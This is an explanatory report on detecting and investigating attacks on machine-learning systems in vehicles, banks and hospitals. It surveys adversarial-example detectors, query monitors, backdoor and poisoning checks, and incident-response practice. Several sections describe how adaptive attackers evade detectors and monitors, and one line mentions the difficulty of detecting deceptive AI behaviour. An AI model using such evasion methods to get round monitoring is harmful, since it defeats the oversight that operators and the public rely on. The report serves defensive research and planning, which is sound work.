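*Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) also reports that a recorder overwrites an earlier event with the new one when it runs out of space, and that recorders lack several kinds of data forensic analysts typically need. The missing data includes security data and details of the firmware, the software built into the vehicle's devices. Without knowing which software version was running, an investigator could not reliably reproduce the model's decision.

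Storing every image would be expensive. Suppose a car has eight cameras, each producing 20 two-megapixel images a second at three bytes per pixel. That is 960 megabytes a second, or about 3.5 terabytes an hour. Even if compression removed 99% of the data, a million cars driving for an hour a day would produce about 35 petabytes daily. A maker would have to choose which moments to upload, perhaps crashes and sudden braking. A car that missed an altered stop sign and met no traffic would neither crash nor brake suddenly, so under that rule it would not upload the images.

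Privacy is another reason to keep less data, because road images can show faces, number plates and where the owner goes. The 2024 review reports that NHTSA considers crash-recorder data the property of the vehicle's owner, although courts can order its release and the maker can sometimes read it remotely. Deleting images quickly protects the people in them but may destroy the only evidence of an attack that nobody recognised at the time.

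Recording may improve for the most automated vehicles. According to UN News (2026), regulations on automated driving require a data storage system and continuous monitoring of on-road performance. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that a working group agreed during drafting to mark the entry for visual images as mandatory. Stored images would help investigators, but someone would still have to suspect manipulation and look for it.

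### Could an investigator recognise a manipulated scene?

Detailed records can reveal which stage of a driving system failed. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a pedestrian. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises the official investigation, which found that the perception system had detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the collision. The system kept changing the pedestrian's label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown", and the planning software never produced a reasonable way to avoid the collision. A five-second recording of speed and braking would not have included these labels.

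This was an ordinary perception failure, but a deliberately altered object might also produce unstable labels. If the maker had kept the images and the exact software, an investigator could digitally remove a suspicious mark and run the model again. If the model then recognised the object consistently, the mark probably caused the error. The investigator would still not know whether someone had put the mark there to mislead cars. Intent was also unclear in the two vehicle incidents reported to Grosse and colleagues.

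Physical evidence may also disappear. The attacker could remove a sticker from a road sign before investigators arrive, or a road crew could replace the sign because it looks vandalised.

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* also describes practical obstacles to investigation. Police officers often stop investigating once they have recorded the scene, the damage, the interviews and any traffic offences. Investigators may need the maker's help to extract and interpret the data, some of which is proprietary, and few have training in automated systems. People generally assume that incidents involving vision systems are accidents. This is reasonable while no attacks on the road have been confirmed, but an investigator who never tests the assumption would record a real attack as an accident.

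Other cars could supply useful evidence while sending little data. If each car uploaded 100 sign readings an hour at 50 bytes each, it would send five kilobytes, compared with 35 gigabytes of compressed images. If cars had read a particular sign as 35 for months and then began reading it as 85 one afternoon, the maker would know where to send someone to photograph it. However, the readings would also record the cars' locations, which would raise privacy problems, and they would not expose a sticker attached to a single moving vehicle.

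### Checking one source against another

A car can compare its sources of information while it drives. For example, radar can detect a solid object where the camera shows empty road. But radar cannot detect that a speed limit sign has been altered, because only a camera can read signs, lane markings and the colour of traffic lights, as Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) of the chipmaker Qualcomm point out in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*.

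Combining sensors does not guarantee safety either. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* cites a 2019 attack on laser sensors that could deceive systems that combine several kinds of sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests five ways of combining cameras and radar against eight camera attacks and three radar attacks. Its researchers knew of no earlier systematic evaluation of this kind. They used recorded driving data rather than cars on the road.

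A stored map could expose the McAfee sign, because it would give the limit as 35. But the map may be out of date, since roadworks can change a limit overnight. Some cars build a map from their own cameras as they drive, so that map can't independently check what the cameras see. In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers altered real road scenes and drove a test vehicle through them. From the vehicle's images, the map-building model could map a fork as a straight road or place a turn too early.

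Another check is to compare successive frames. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, a car that first sees a sign 30 metres ahead should see it in about 45 frames before passing it. A sign that appears in only three of them is suspicious, though a lorry may have blocked the view. A false sign standing by the road would appear in all 45 frames and pass the check.

Chen and colleagues compare two models that examine the same frame. One draws boxes around objects, and the other marks each object's outline. The models agree on an object if they give it the same label and roughly the same position. If a is the share of the first model's objects on which they agree, and b the share of the second's, the consistency score is

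C = 2ab/(a + b).

The car treats a frame as manipulated if C falls below a chosen threshold. In tests on 1,000 road images, the best pairs of models almost perfectly separated altered images from clean ones. The models in these pairs had similar designs, so it is a little surprising that they made different mistakes. An attack on one often fooled the other too, but the two then detected different false objects.

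The researchers also tested an adaptive attacker, who knows about the check and tries to make the two models' errors match.

| Attack | Average consistency score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| On the box model only | 0.10 |
| On the outline model only | 0.06 |
| On both models | 0.34 |
| On both, with matching errors | 0.52 |

The last attack greatly reduced both models' accuracy and was harder to detect. Even in the reported version that was hardest to detect, an altered image had a 95% chance of scoring lower than a clean one.

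These attacks changed the whole image digitally and produced many errors at once. A smaller attack might escape detection. Suppose both models would normally find the same 12 objects, and an attacker hides one pedestrian from the box model. Then a = 11/11, b = 11/12 and C ≈ 0.96, which is higher than the average for clean images. The researchers write that their method works wherever the alteration is, and report that it detected a physical patch aimed at traffic signs. But in a busy street, one dangerous disagreement between the models might barely lower a score calculated for the whole frame.

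At 20 frames a second, a check for attacks that wrongly flags one frame in 1,000 would raise 72 false alarms an hour. A car could wait for several suspicious frames in a row before reacting, but rain or a dirty lens can also make several frames in a row look suspicious, and waiting leaves less time to brake.

A maker may not learn of an attack even when the car's own check prevents harm. If a car reads an altered speed limit sign as 85, finds 35 on its map and keeps to 35, it protects its passengers and nobody has a fault to report. Unless the car records the disagreement and sends it to someone who investigates, the sign may stay in place and mislead another car that has no map to check.

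## Which technical signals can reveal an attack, and how reliable are they?

Qualcomm's check compares two models' outputs for the same camera frame. Researchers have proposed many other ways to find traces of an attack in a model's inputs, queries, training data or outputs. These detectors often catch nearly all attacks in their inventors' own tests, but many do far worse against attackers who know about them and adapt.

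| Method | What it looks for | What the organisation must keep | Attacks it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on single inputs | An input that the model handles oddly | The input and its test score | Evasion |
| Query-pattern detection | Queries that are suspiciously related | Past queries, or fingerprints of them | Evasion, while the attacker is experimenting; model extraction |
| Checks on training data and models | Records or hidden patterns that control an answer | Training data with its origin, or the model itself | Poisoning and backdoors |
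| Drift tests | A change in a whole batch of inputs | A reference batch and recent inputs | Extraction, widespread evasion, crude poisoning |
| Disagreement between models | Different answers to the same input | Every model's answer | Evasion |

Membership inference is missing from the last column because it may leave no pattern to find.

Most evaluations used three public image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (larger photographs). These benchmarks make results easy to compare, but none consists of payments, medical scans or images from a car's cameras.

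### Testing one input at a time

Evasion by hidden noise depends on fine detail that a person would ignore. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) compares the model's answer for each image with its answer for a simplified copy, which has fewer colours or has neighbouring pixels smoothed together. A simplified stop sign still looks like a stop sign, so the two answers should be similar if the original is clean. They may differ if it contains hidden noise, because the simplification may remove that noise.

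Let gᵢ(x) be the probability that the model gives to class i for the original image x, and x′ the simplified copy. The score is

s = Σ |gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x′)|,

which ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose the model gives "stop" 10%, "speed limit" 85% and "other" 5% for the original, and 80%, 15% and 5% for the copy. Then s = 0.70 + 0.70 + 0 = 1.40. Xu and colleagues try several simplifications, keep the highest score and flag the image if it exceeds a threshold. They chose the threshold so that no more than 5% of a sample of harmless images exceeded it. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.14, which would have flagged this example.

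| Collection | Successful attacks detected | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 86% | 8.3% |

The detector performed below these averages in some cases. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 21% of successful images from one of the oldest and simplest attacks. The researchers suspect that this attack makes larger changes, which simplification does not remove. Detection also fell when they allowed fewer false alarms. At a false-alarm rate (the share of harmless inputs flagged) of 1.3% on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 62% of successful attacks.

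Xu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, but only on MNIST. With no limit on changes to the image, the attacker fooled both the model and the detector in 68% of attempts, though many of the resulting images would have looked suspicious to a person. When each pixel could change by no more than 30% of the full brightness range, the attacker succeeded in at most 1% of attempts.

Another single-input test measures how far an input lies from the training data. The detector takes the numbers the model calculates just before its answer and compares them with those for training images with the same label. If few training images are similar, it flags the input. This should work well on an image unlike any in the training data, such as a photograph of a cat sent to a chest X-ray model. It works less well on evasion. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017)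 tested a detector of this kind on CIFAR-10 and found that the altered image looked more typical to the detector than the original 80% of the time.

In a study of ten detectors, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector could evade all ten. Five gave no extra protection against such an attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. Two of the ten used a neural network trained to recognise altered images. Both caught at least 98% of altered images of digits when the attacker did not know about them, but an attacker with full knowledge evaded them every time. An attacker who knew the type of detector, but not its parameters, still succeeded 98% of the time.

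Some of the original results depended on weak attacks. One detector caught 99% of images from simple attacks, but 81% from a stronger one, while also flagging 28% of harmless images. Another worked on MNIST largely because the attack turned the black borders around the digits very slightly grey. Medical scans often have black borders too, so a detector tested on a single type of scan could look good for the same reason.

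### Why is detection so difficult?

Noticing that somebody has altered an image is closer in difficulty to working out what the original showed than it may seem. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that a detector that works against every alteration up to a size ε can be turned into a classifier that gives the right answer despite every alteration up to ε/2.

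The classifier first runs the detector on the altered image. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier uses the label that comes with it. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the unaltered original, which is within ε/2 of the altered image. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered image, and therefore within ε of the original. By assumption, the detector never accepts a wrongly labelled image that close to the original, so the label must be right. Searching so many images would take far too long in practice, but the argument can be used to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible.

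Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier much more resistant to attack than any that had been built. Feature squeezing's results on ImageNet, for example, implied a classifier with at least 67% accuracy under attack, while the best existing one reached 54%. For a detector tested on CIFAR-10, the figures were 75% and 30%.

Either these researchers had unknowingly made a breakthrough, or their tests had missed stronger attacks. Tramèr thought the second more likely, because most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks and other researchers later broke several of the detectors. The proof does not rule out a slow classifier that is much more robust than a fast one, but Tramèr knew of no way to build such a classifier.

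The proof also applies only to measures of distance that obey the usual rules of geometry. The size of a patch does not obey them, so the proof does not directly cover a sticker on a road sign.

Researchers now test detectors against adaptive attackers more often, but they have not solved the problem. *Learning to Verify* (November 2026) still describes detection as potentially as hard as robust classification when the attacker is fully informed, and recommends attacking each detector directly. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on one attack and tests it on four others, which is fairer than using the same attack for both. It also tests the detector against an attacker who knows about it. The images again come from general benchmarks, including CIFAR-10.

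### Looking for an attacker's experiments

An attacker who sees only a model's answers has to experiment, and his queries tend to resemble one another. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, therefore keep a history of each account's queries. A neural network, E, converts every image into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists even if one is slightly rotated. For each new query q, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries, q₁ to q₅₀, and raises an alarm if

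(1/50) × Σ ‖E(q) − E(qᵢ)‖ < τ.

The left side is the average distance to those 50 queries. The researchers set the threshold τ so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images sent in random order.

In tests on CIFAR-10, two attacks eventually succeeded every time, but one set off an average of 288 alarms over about 14,700 queries, and the other 6,377 over about 325,000. If the service closed an account after each alarm, the attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one successful image.

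*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with recent queries from all accounts, which makes extra accounts less useful to an attacker. It rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into segments and turns each segment into a short code called a hash. A selection of these hashes forms the image's fingerprint. Nearly identical images share many hashes, so the system can match them without comparing every pixel. It flagged most attacks after two to six queries, and the slowest to detect after fewer than 40 on average. When the service rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded.

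Feng, Fawaz and colleagues later tested both of these query-pattern detectors and two others against new adaptive attacks, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). The attack success rate rose from close to 0% against the best detector to almost 100% against all four, using a number of queries that would be practical for a real attacker.

A defender can respond by lowering the level of similarity that counts as suspicious, but harmless queries are often similar too. A security camera sends many nearly identical frames, and a bank customer may buy the same coffee every morning. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks detectors based on query similarity can catch at a given false-alarm rate.

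In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) try to reduce false alarms by also examining the model's scores. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores depend on one another, whereas the researchers expect the scores for similar harmless frames to vary independently. Their detector caught up to 100% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier system. It also withstood the adaptive attack that Feng and colleagues introduced.

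That is an improvement, but the assumption about harmless frames may not hold in a car. As the car approaches a sign, the sign looks larger, so the model's confidence should rise steadily even without an attacker.

All these detectors miss an attacker who experiments on his own copy of a model, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The defender's best chance may then be to detect the earlier theft of the model.

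### Recognising that someone is copying a model

Someone copying a model chooses queries to learn as much as possible from each answer. *PRADA* (2018) looks for signs of this in the distances between one client's queries. For each new query, the detector notes the model's answer and measures the distance to the most similar stored query that received the same answer. It begins testing after it has collected more than 100 distances, and first discards extreme values. For ordinary use, the remaining distances should roughly follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. The detector checks this with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

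W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in order of size, x̄ is their average and aᵢ are constants worked out from the normal distribution. W is close to 1 if the distances fit that distribution and lower if they do not. The detector raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ.

The researchers tested four extraction attacks on a model that recognised photographs of road signs. With δ = 0.87, the detector raised no false alarms but missed one attack. With δ = 0.94, it caught three attacks within 440 queries and the fourth after 5,020, but raised a false alarm in 0.1% of batches of 50 harmless queries.

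The 0.1% figure excludes the test most like driving, in which the model received 30 pictures of each sign, taken from closer and closer. This harmless sequence caused many false alarms at δ = 0.94, the setting that caught every attack, so that setting was unsuitable for a car.

An alarm may also come after some of the damage is done. On MNIST, PRADA detected one attack after about 130 queries. By then, the attacker's copy had an agreement score of about 83% with the original, compared with 98% after the full attack of 102,400 queries.

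An adaptive attacker would need roughly four to eleven times as many queries to avoid detection by PRADA. The researchers call this a lower limit because they calculated the necessary distances between queries without creating the queries themselves, and several simple ways of creating them failed. The attacker could also use several accounts, since PRADA examines each client separately. *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA misses newer extraction attacks, including one that uses ordinary pictures from unrelated collections. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) similarly concludes that query analysis works well against large numbers of structured queries but may fail when an attacker imitates normal use.

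The most recent evidence comes from chatbots. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested a monitor on real conversations and found that it could catch simple attempts to copy a model through many accounts. But the paper describes query monitoring as only a partial defence, because the monitor detects coordinated changes of topic rather than copying itself. A customer who tests a model from ten accounts therefore looks much like an attacker. If an attacker's queries have the same statistical distribution as genuine ones, no monitor that uses only queries can tell them apart. This limit is mathematical, so it should apply equally to a bank's fraud model.

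Banks would have a more basic problem with PRADA. A cardholder who makes two payments a day takes 50 days to make 100, and the bank may have retrained its model many times by then. Grouping payments by device or merchant would be faster but would mix unrelated customers.

### Checking training data and finished models

Poisoning happens before the model is put into use, so the evidence is in the training data or the model. Suppose 1,000 training pictures are labelled "speed limit", but 30 of them show stop signs with a yellow sticker. The model learns to recognise 970 by the number on the sign and 30 by the sticker. Activation clustering records the model's internal values for all 1,000 pictures and divides the pictures into two groups. A small, clearly separate group is suspicious. Another method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which these values vary most and flags the pictures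 that lie furthest along it.

Both methods can also flag small groups of harmless data, such as scans from a hospital's one old machine. They are less reliable when there is little data. If an attacker has altered three of the 64 images used to adapt a medical model, as in the experiment described earlier, the methods could confuse them with three unusual but genuine images.

A hospital without the training data may still be able to check a finished model for a backdoor by searching for a small pattern that changes the answer on almost any image. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022) lists two tools for examining finished models, DeepInspect and TABOR. It also lists fine-pruning, which removes parts of a neural network that are inactive on clean inputs. This may disable a backdoor without revealing who put it there.

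These checks are useful mainly because they can find a backdoor before anyone uses it, but a model that passes them may still contain one. Vassilev and colleagues report a theoretical result which means that every such check has to assume something about what the backdoor looks like. A search for small patches, for example, could miss faint noise spread over a whole image. Suppliers are better placed than their customers to run these checks.

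### Comparing whole batches of inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one measurement at a time, such as the payment amount. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares complete inputs. Let A be the average similarity between pairs of inputs within the first batch, B the same for the second batch, and C the average similarity between inputs from different batches. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = A + B − 2C.

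If both batches come from the same source, A, B and C are about equal and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, an analyst shuffles the inputs between the batches many times and checks how often the shuffled batches differ as much as the original ones.

This test failed badly at detecting evasion attacks. Carlini and Wagner found that it could not distinguish a batch of 100 altered digits from ordinary ones, and it also failed with 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 images. The suspicious batches contained only attacks, which is a much easier case than a bank would face.

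*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) reports better results with MMD on queries to language models. When 5% of the traffic came from an attacker, the test caught 84% of cases. An adaptive attacker reduced that to 70% but ended up with a worse copy of the model. When the attacker sent at least 10% of the traffic, the test caught every case. MMD probably worked better here than on images altered for evasion because those images stay very close to normal ones, whereas someone copying a model may ask about unusual subjects.

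Even these results would be hard to reproduce at a large bank. If 100 of a day's 1,000,000 payments are attacks, they make up 0.01% of the total, one five-hundredth of the smallest share in that experiment. Testing each merchant or group of devices separately would raise the share, but the extra tests would produce more false alarms.

### Asking more than one model

An input that fools one model may not fool another, so disagreement between models can signal an attack. The version of this method that needs the least computing uses a single neural network and switches off random parts of it each time it examines the input. The detector accepts the input if 30 randomised copies give similar answers and raises an alarm if their answers vary too much.

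Carlini and Wagner found this the most effective of the ten detectors they tested. It caught 75% of altered digits and 95% of altered CIFAR-10 images when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector evaded it 98% of the time, but had to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much as an unaware attacker did. People still couldn't see the changes.

Two models that do different jobs, like those in Qualcomm's check, may be harder to fool at the same time. Radar provides a more independent check because it does not depend on the camera.

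A bank could easily score the same payment with a neural network and a random forest and compare the results. The 2025 fraud experiment tested both models, but the attacker trained against each one separately, so the results do not show how often one would have caught a payment that fooled the other. Two models trained on the same wrongly labelled frauds could also make the same mistakes.

### How many alarms would be real?

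A detector can have impressive percentages and still be almost useless when attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks. The detector catches 90% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It raises 90 true alarms and 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false ones, so only

90/(90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

of alarms are real. At five minutes each, the alarms would take about 840 hours a day to investigate, or 105 people working eight-hour shifts. Staff already worn out by drift alarms would probably stop looking.

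The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 50% |

The false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.009% before half the alarms are real. Feature squeezing's rate of 4–8% is hundreds of times that. Stateful detection's rate of 0.1% is about eleven times that, and Chen and colleagues say a lower rate may be necessary in practice. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more attacks.

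An attacker who adapts to the detector makes its alarms even less reliable. If the attacker reduces the detection rate from 90% to 10%, the detector raises 10 true alarms a day and the same 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

Most published tests are also too small to show that a detector meets the 0.009% target. By the rule used earlier for empty records, a detector that raises no false alarms on n harmless inputs could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n. Showing that it meets the target would therefore take more than 33,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and Xu and colleagues checked their false-alarm rates on only about 500 images for each collection. A bank handling a million payments a day receives 33,000 in less than an hour, but because of label delay, it can't be sure straight away which were harmless.

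The number of false alarms also depends on whether the false-alarm rate applies to single queries or to batches. PRADA's rate of 0.1% applied to batches of 50 queries. A million queries a day make 20,000 batches, so that rate would produce about 20 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. Query-pattern detection has an advantage because one alarm can cover a long series of related queries. An organisation can get a similar benefit from a single-input test by investigating only accounts that set off several alarms. This works less well if the same honest customers keep setting off the detector because their habits are unusual.

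### Which methods have researchers tested in realistic conditions?

None of the evaluations described above used payment data, and some of the methods would need redesigning for it because a payment has no neighbouring pixels to smooth. The evidence for vehicles is better, but it comes from stored images rather than from cars on the road.

In the table, "benchmarks" means general image collections such as CIFAR-10, which at least resemble the setting in that the model reads images. "Realistic" means the kind of data the setting produces. A dash means these evaluations have no results for the setting.

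| Method | Fraud detection | Diagnosis | Vehicle control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | – | Benchmarks | Benchmarks |
| Distance from training data | – | Benchmarks | Benchmarks |
| Stateful detection and Blacklight | – | Benchmarks | Benchmarks |
| PRADA | – | Benchmarks | Realistic (road-sign photographs) |
| Checks for poisoning and backdoors | – | – | – |
| MMD drift test | – | Benchmarks | Benchmarks |
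| Randomised copies of one model | – | Benchmarks | Benchmarks |
| Qualcomm's comparison of two models | – | – | Realistic (road images) |

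## How should an organisation set up detection and response?

A detector is of little use unless somebody investigates its alarms and the organisation knows how to respond to a real attack. A 2020 paper by Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues offered many ideas about how to arrange this. It compared the protection of models with Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle for ordinary software and listed twelve gaps. Five concerned building a model, three preparing it for use and four responding to an attack.

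NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 draft that adapts NIST's general security framework to AI, contains similar ideas. NIST based it on published literature, expert advice and public workshops. In November 2026, the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST (2026) has also published a discussion draft of security controls for predictive models. It relies on an organisation already having a standard set of ordinary controls, which many small firms may not have.

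### List the models and decide which attacks matter

An organisation first needs to list the models it has. Suppliers increasingly build AI into ordinary products, and NIST warns that buyers may struggle to identify it. Each entry should give the model's version, its supplier, the source of its training data and the other systems that use its outputs. It should also name an owner. NIST recommends making a human responsible for what each AI system does, which would help reduce the confusion over responsibility that interviewers found.

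Existing documents may not contain all this information. In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) cites a study in which fewer than half of the models had a model card, a short document that describes a model and its limits. Fewer than 20% of those cards had a completed section on risks and limitations. Appel proposes adding a security section to model cards and to the equivalent documents for datasets.

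The owner can then ask who can send inputs to the model, see its outputs or change its training data, and who would gain from an error. An engineer in the 2020 interviews asked, "If system is spoofed, what is the worst possible outcome?" The answers help the owner rank the attacks. If a bank's customers learn only whether a payment went through, each query reveals less to someone copying the fraud model than if they could see a score, so the bank might worry more about evasion than extraction.

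Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating an attack's impact through threat modelling, a structured review of how somebody could attack a system, and its likelihood through red teaming, in which an independent team attacks the system. However, red teaming does not show how often criminals will attempt the attack.

### Record what the model did

Siva Kumar and colleagues recommend that developers identify the "high impact activities" in their systems, log them and send the events to the SIEM. They also propose testing the log for gaps by carrying out each attack the organisation fears and checking that the recorded events can be traced back to it.

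A useful log contains the input as the model received it, the output, the model version and the caller for each decision. NIST adds the detection thresholds and other settings in force at the time. A bank that refuses payments scoring above 0.5 will approve one that scores 0.45, but it will refuse the same payment after lowering the threshold to 0.4. If the log omits the threshold, an investigator could mistake this for a change in the model.

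A bank could keep its full records, including every payment, in a separate store and send the SIEM only events that an analyst might act on, such as a new model version, a changed threshold, a bulk edit of training labels or a suspicious series of payments. Each event would carry a reference number for the full record. Both systems should use the same account and device identifiers so that an analyst can connect a payment with a login.

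### Write rules and rehearse

Analysts who find a sign of an attack can turn it into a detection rule. Siva Kumar and colleagues propose writing these rules in a common format such as Sigma, which security teams already use to share rules about ordinary intrusions. For example, a rule might flag a device that has five payments refused within 24 hours and then one approved for a different amount.

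Sharing a rule is also risky, because an attacker who reads this one can switch devices after four refusals. Banks could share the general pattern while each keeps its own numbers secret.

An attacker may also try to train the detector to ignore them. NIST describes someone who repeatedly sets off a network alarm without doing harm until the detector, which keeps learning, treats the behaviour as a false alarm and stops reporting it. A person should therefore approve changes to the detector before they take effect.

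Simulated attacks show whether the rules and the staff work together. Suppose a bank's testers simulate 20 attacks without warning the analysts, who notice five. The estimated detection rate is 25%, but with so few attacks the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%, at 95% confidence. The result also applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

The exercise should continue after the alarm. Participants in NIST's 2025 workshops told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Rehearsing the response can reveal that the model's owner has left the company or that nobody on the night shift has permission to change the threshold.

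### Prepare for a real attack

Responders need to find out what an attack has affected and stop it spreading. In a ransomware attack, they disconnect the infected machines. Siva Kumar and colleagues explain that an attack on a model is harder to contain because other systems may depend on the model. A bank might use a model's fraud score to set spending limits as well as to refuse payments, so switching off the model could disrupt both.

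Responders also need to preserve evidence. Siva Kumar and colleagues list the model file, queries, training data and hardware among the evidence an investigator might need, but do not specify which matter for each attack. NIST suggests also keeping the dataset version, training settings and training date. A bank that retrains its model every day needs to save each version, or the one that misjudged a payment may no longer exist when the customer disputes it.

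Recovery can mean restoring data from a backup, going back to an older version of the system or, in the hardest cases, retraining the model completely. NIST recommends keeping protected, regularly tested backups of models, clean training data and configuration files. But a backup from last month will not help if the poisoning began three months ago. An older model may also be open to the same evasion attack, and NIST warns that building a resistant replacement may be difficult.

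### Which practices have evidence of an effect?

Most of these recommendations rest on expert judgement. The table separates those from practices supported by at least some evidence, including results described in earlier sections.

| Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A security routine throughout development | Fewer reported flaws in ordinary software |
| Query-pattern rules | Good results in benchmark tests, but adaptive attackers evaded several detectors |
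| Simulated attacks | Testers found real weaknesses, for example in a hospital's network |
| Lists of models, named owners, SIEM integration, shared rules and rollback plans | Expert judgement |

The figures for ordinary software come from Microsoft, which developed its routine after the CodeRed worm exploited a one-line programming error in 2001. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, the number of reported vulnerabilities then fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database software. Other changes to the products may explain part of the fall. Programmers can also often correct such flaws in code directly, but they cannot correct a model's weakness to evasion by changing one line.

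The other practices can still be useful despite the lack of experiments. No trial is needed to show that an investigator can't examine a payment record the bank never kept. It is much less certain how many attacks a bank would catch by following all the advice, or whether the benefit would justify the cost.

NIST's newest work on monitoring does not settle how an organisation should set up detection and response. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops, where participants described a lack of trusted standards and asked who should do the monitoring. Their report concentrates on generative AI. The only barrier it lists specifically under security monitoring is the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI, which has little to do with a fraudster who disguises payments.

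### A monitoring plan for a card-fraud model

This plan uses the bank from the earlier example, whose model stops 800 of the 1,000 frauds among its 1,000,000 daily payments. The numbers are illustrative, and a real bank would first spend several weeks measuring its own.

| Part of the plan | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Events logged | For every payment, including refused ones: inputs, score, threshold, decision, model version, card, device and merchant; later, the label with its date and source |
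| Random sample | Each day, reviewers who cannot see the scores check 300 approved payments that scored just below the threshold, and 100 refused payments |
| Alarm threshold | Ten or more suspicious series of payments in a day |
| First call | The fraud analyst on duty, who looks for an ordinary explanation |
| Second call, if there is none within an hour | The model's owner and the security team's incident manager |
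| Replacement during the check | Rules and investigators for the affected payments; the last validated model if somebody has tampered with the current one |

A series is suspicious if it matches the rule about five refusals and an approval. Honest customers will produce some too, for example when a shop's payment page is faulty. If the bank normally sees an average of four a day, arriving independently, an alarm set to go off at ten or more a day would give a false alarm on about 0.8% of days, or roughly once every four months. If an attacker added eight series a day, the alarm would have about a 76% chance of going off on the first day and a 94% chance of going off within two days. An attacker who used a new device for each payment would avoid it altogether.

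The random sample is a check that does not depend on the rule. Reviewers ask cardholders whether they made the payment, including cardholders whose payments the bank refused, so the bank gets most of its answers without waiting for a dispute.

The bank should sample approved payments that score just below the threshold, rather than sampling evenly from the whole day's total. Only 200 of the day's roughly 999,000 approved payments are fraudulent, so an even daily sample of 300 would contain one fraud about every 17 days. Suppose 10,000 payments score just below the threshold and 100 of them are fraudulent. A daily sample of 300 from this group would contain about three frauds a day, or 21 a week, and the weekly number would normally vary by about five either way. If an attacker added 100 disguised payments a day to the group, the weekly number would rise to about 42, which the bank would notice.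 If the attacker added only 20 a day, it would rise to about 25, which could easily be chance. The sample would also miss an attacker whose payments scored far below the threshold.

Replacing the whole model during the check could do more harm than the attack. If the bank's backup rules catch 60% of fraud instead of 80%, they let through an extra 200 frauds a day, ten times the 20 that an attacker might disguise. The bank should therefore usually keep the model running for most payments and send only those that resemble the attack to investigators. This doesn't apply if someone has tampered with the model itself, because nobody yet knows which of its answers are wrong.

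Before returning to an older version of the model, the bank can run the attacker's recorded payments through it. If the current model approved 20 disguised payments and the old one approves 18 of them, going back will achieve little. The owner can restore normal operation once a corrected model stops the disguised payments and still performs well on ordinary ones. The attacker may find another trick, so the bank should also test the corrected model on variations of the recorded payments.

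### Hospitals and vehicles

A hospital that buys its diagnostic model has to put much of this plan into the contract. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* warns that most organisations acquire models with little or no means of judging their risks, although its example is large language models. The supplier should agree to share its logs, report new versions and answer urgent calls at any hour. The hospital can keep each scan with the model's result and version number, and ask a radiologist to read a random sample without seeing the model's answer. This second reading would not expose a tumour an attacker had erased from the scan. During an investigation, radiologists can work without the model, but the hospital needs to plan for slower reading and decide which patients come first.

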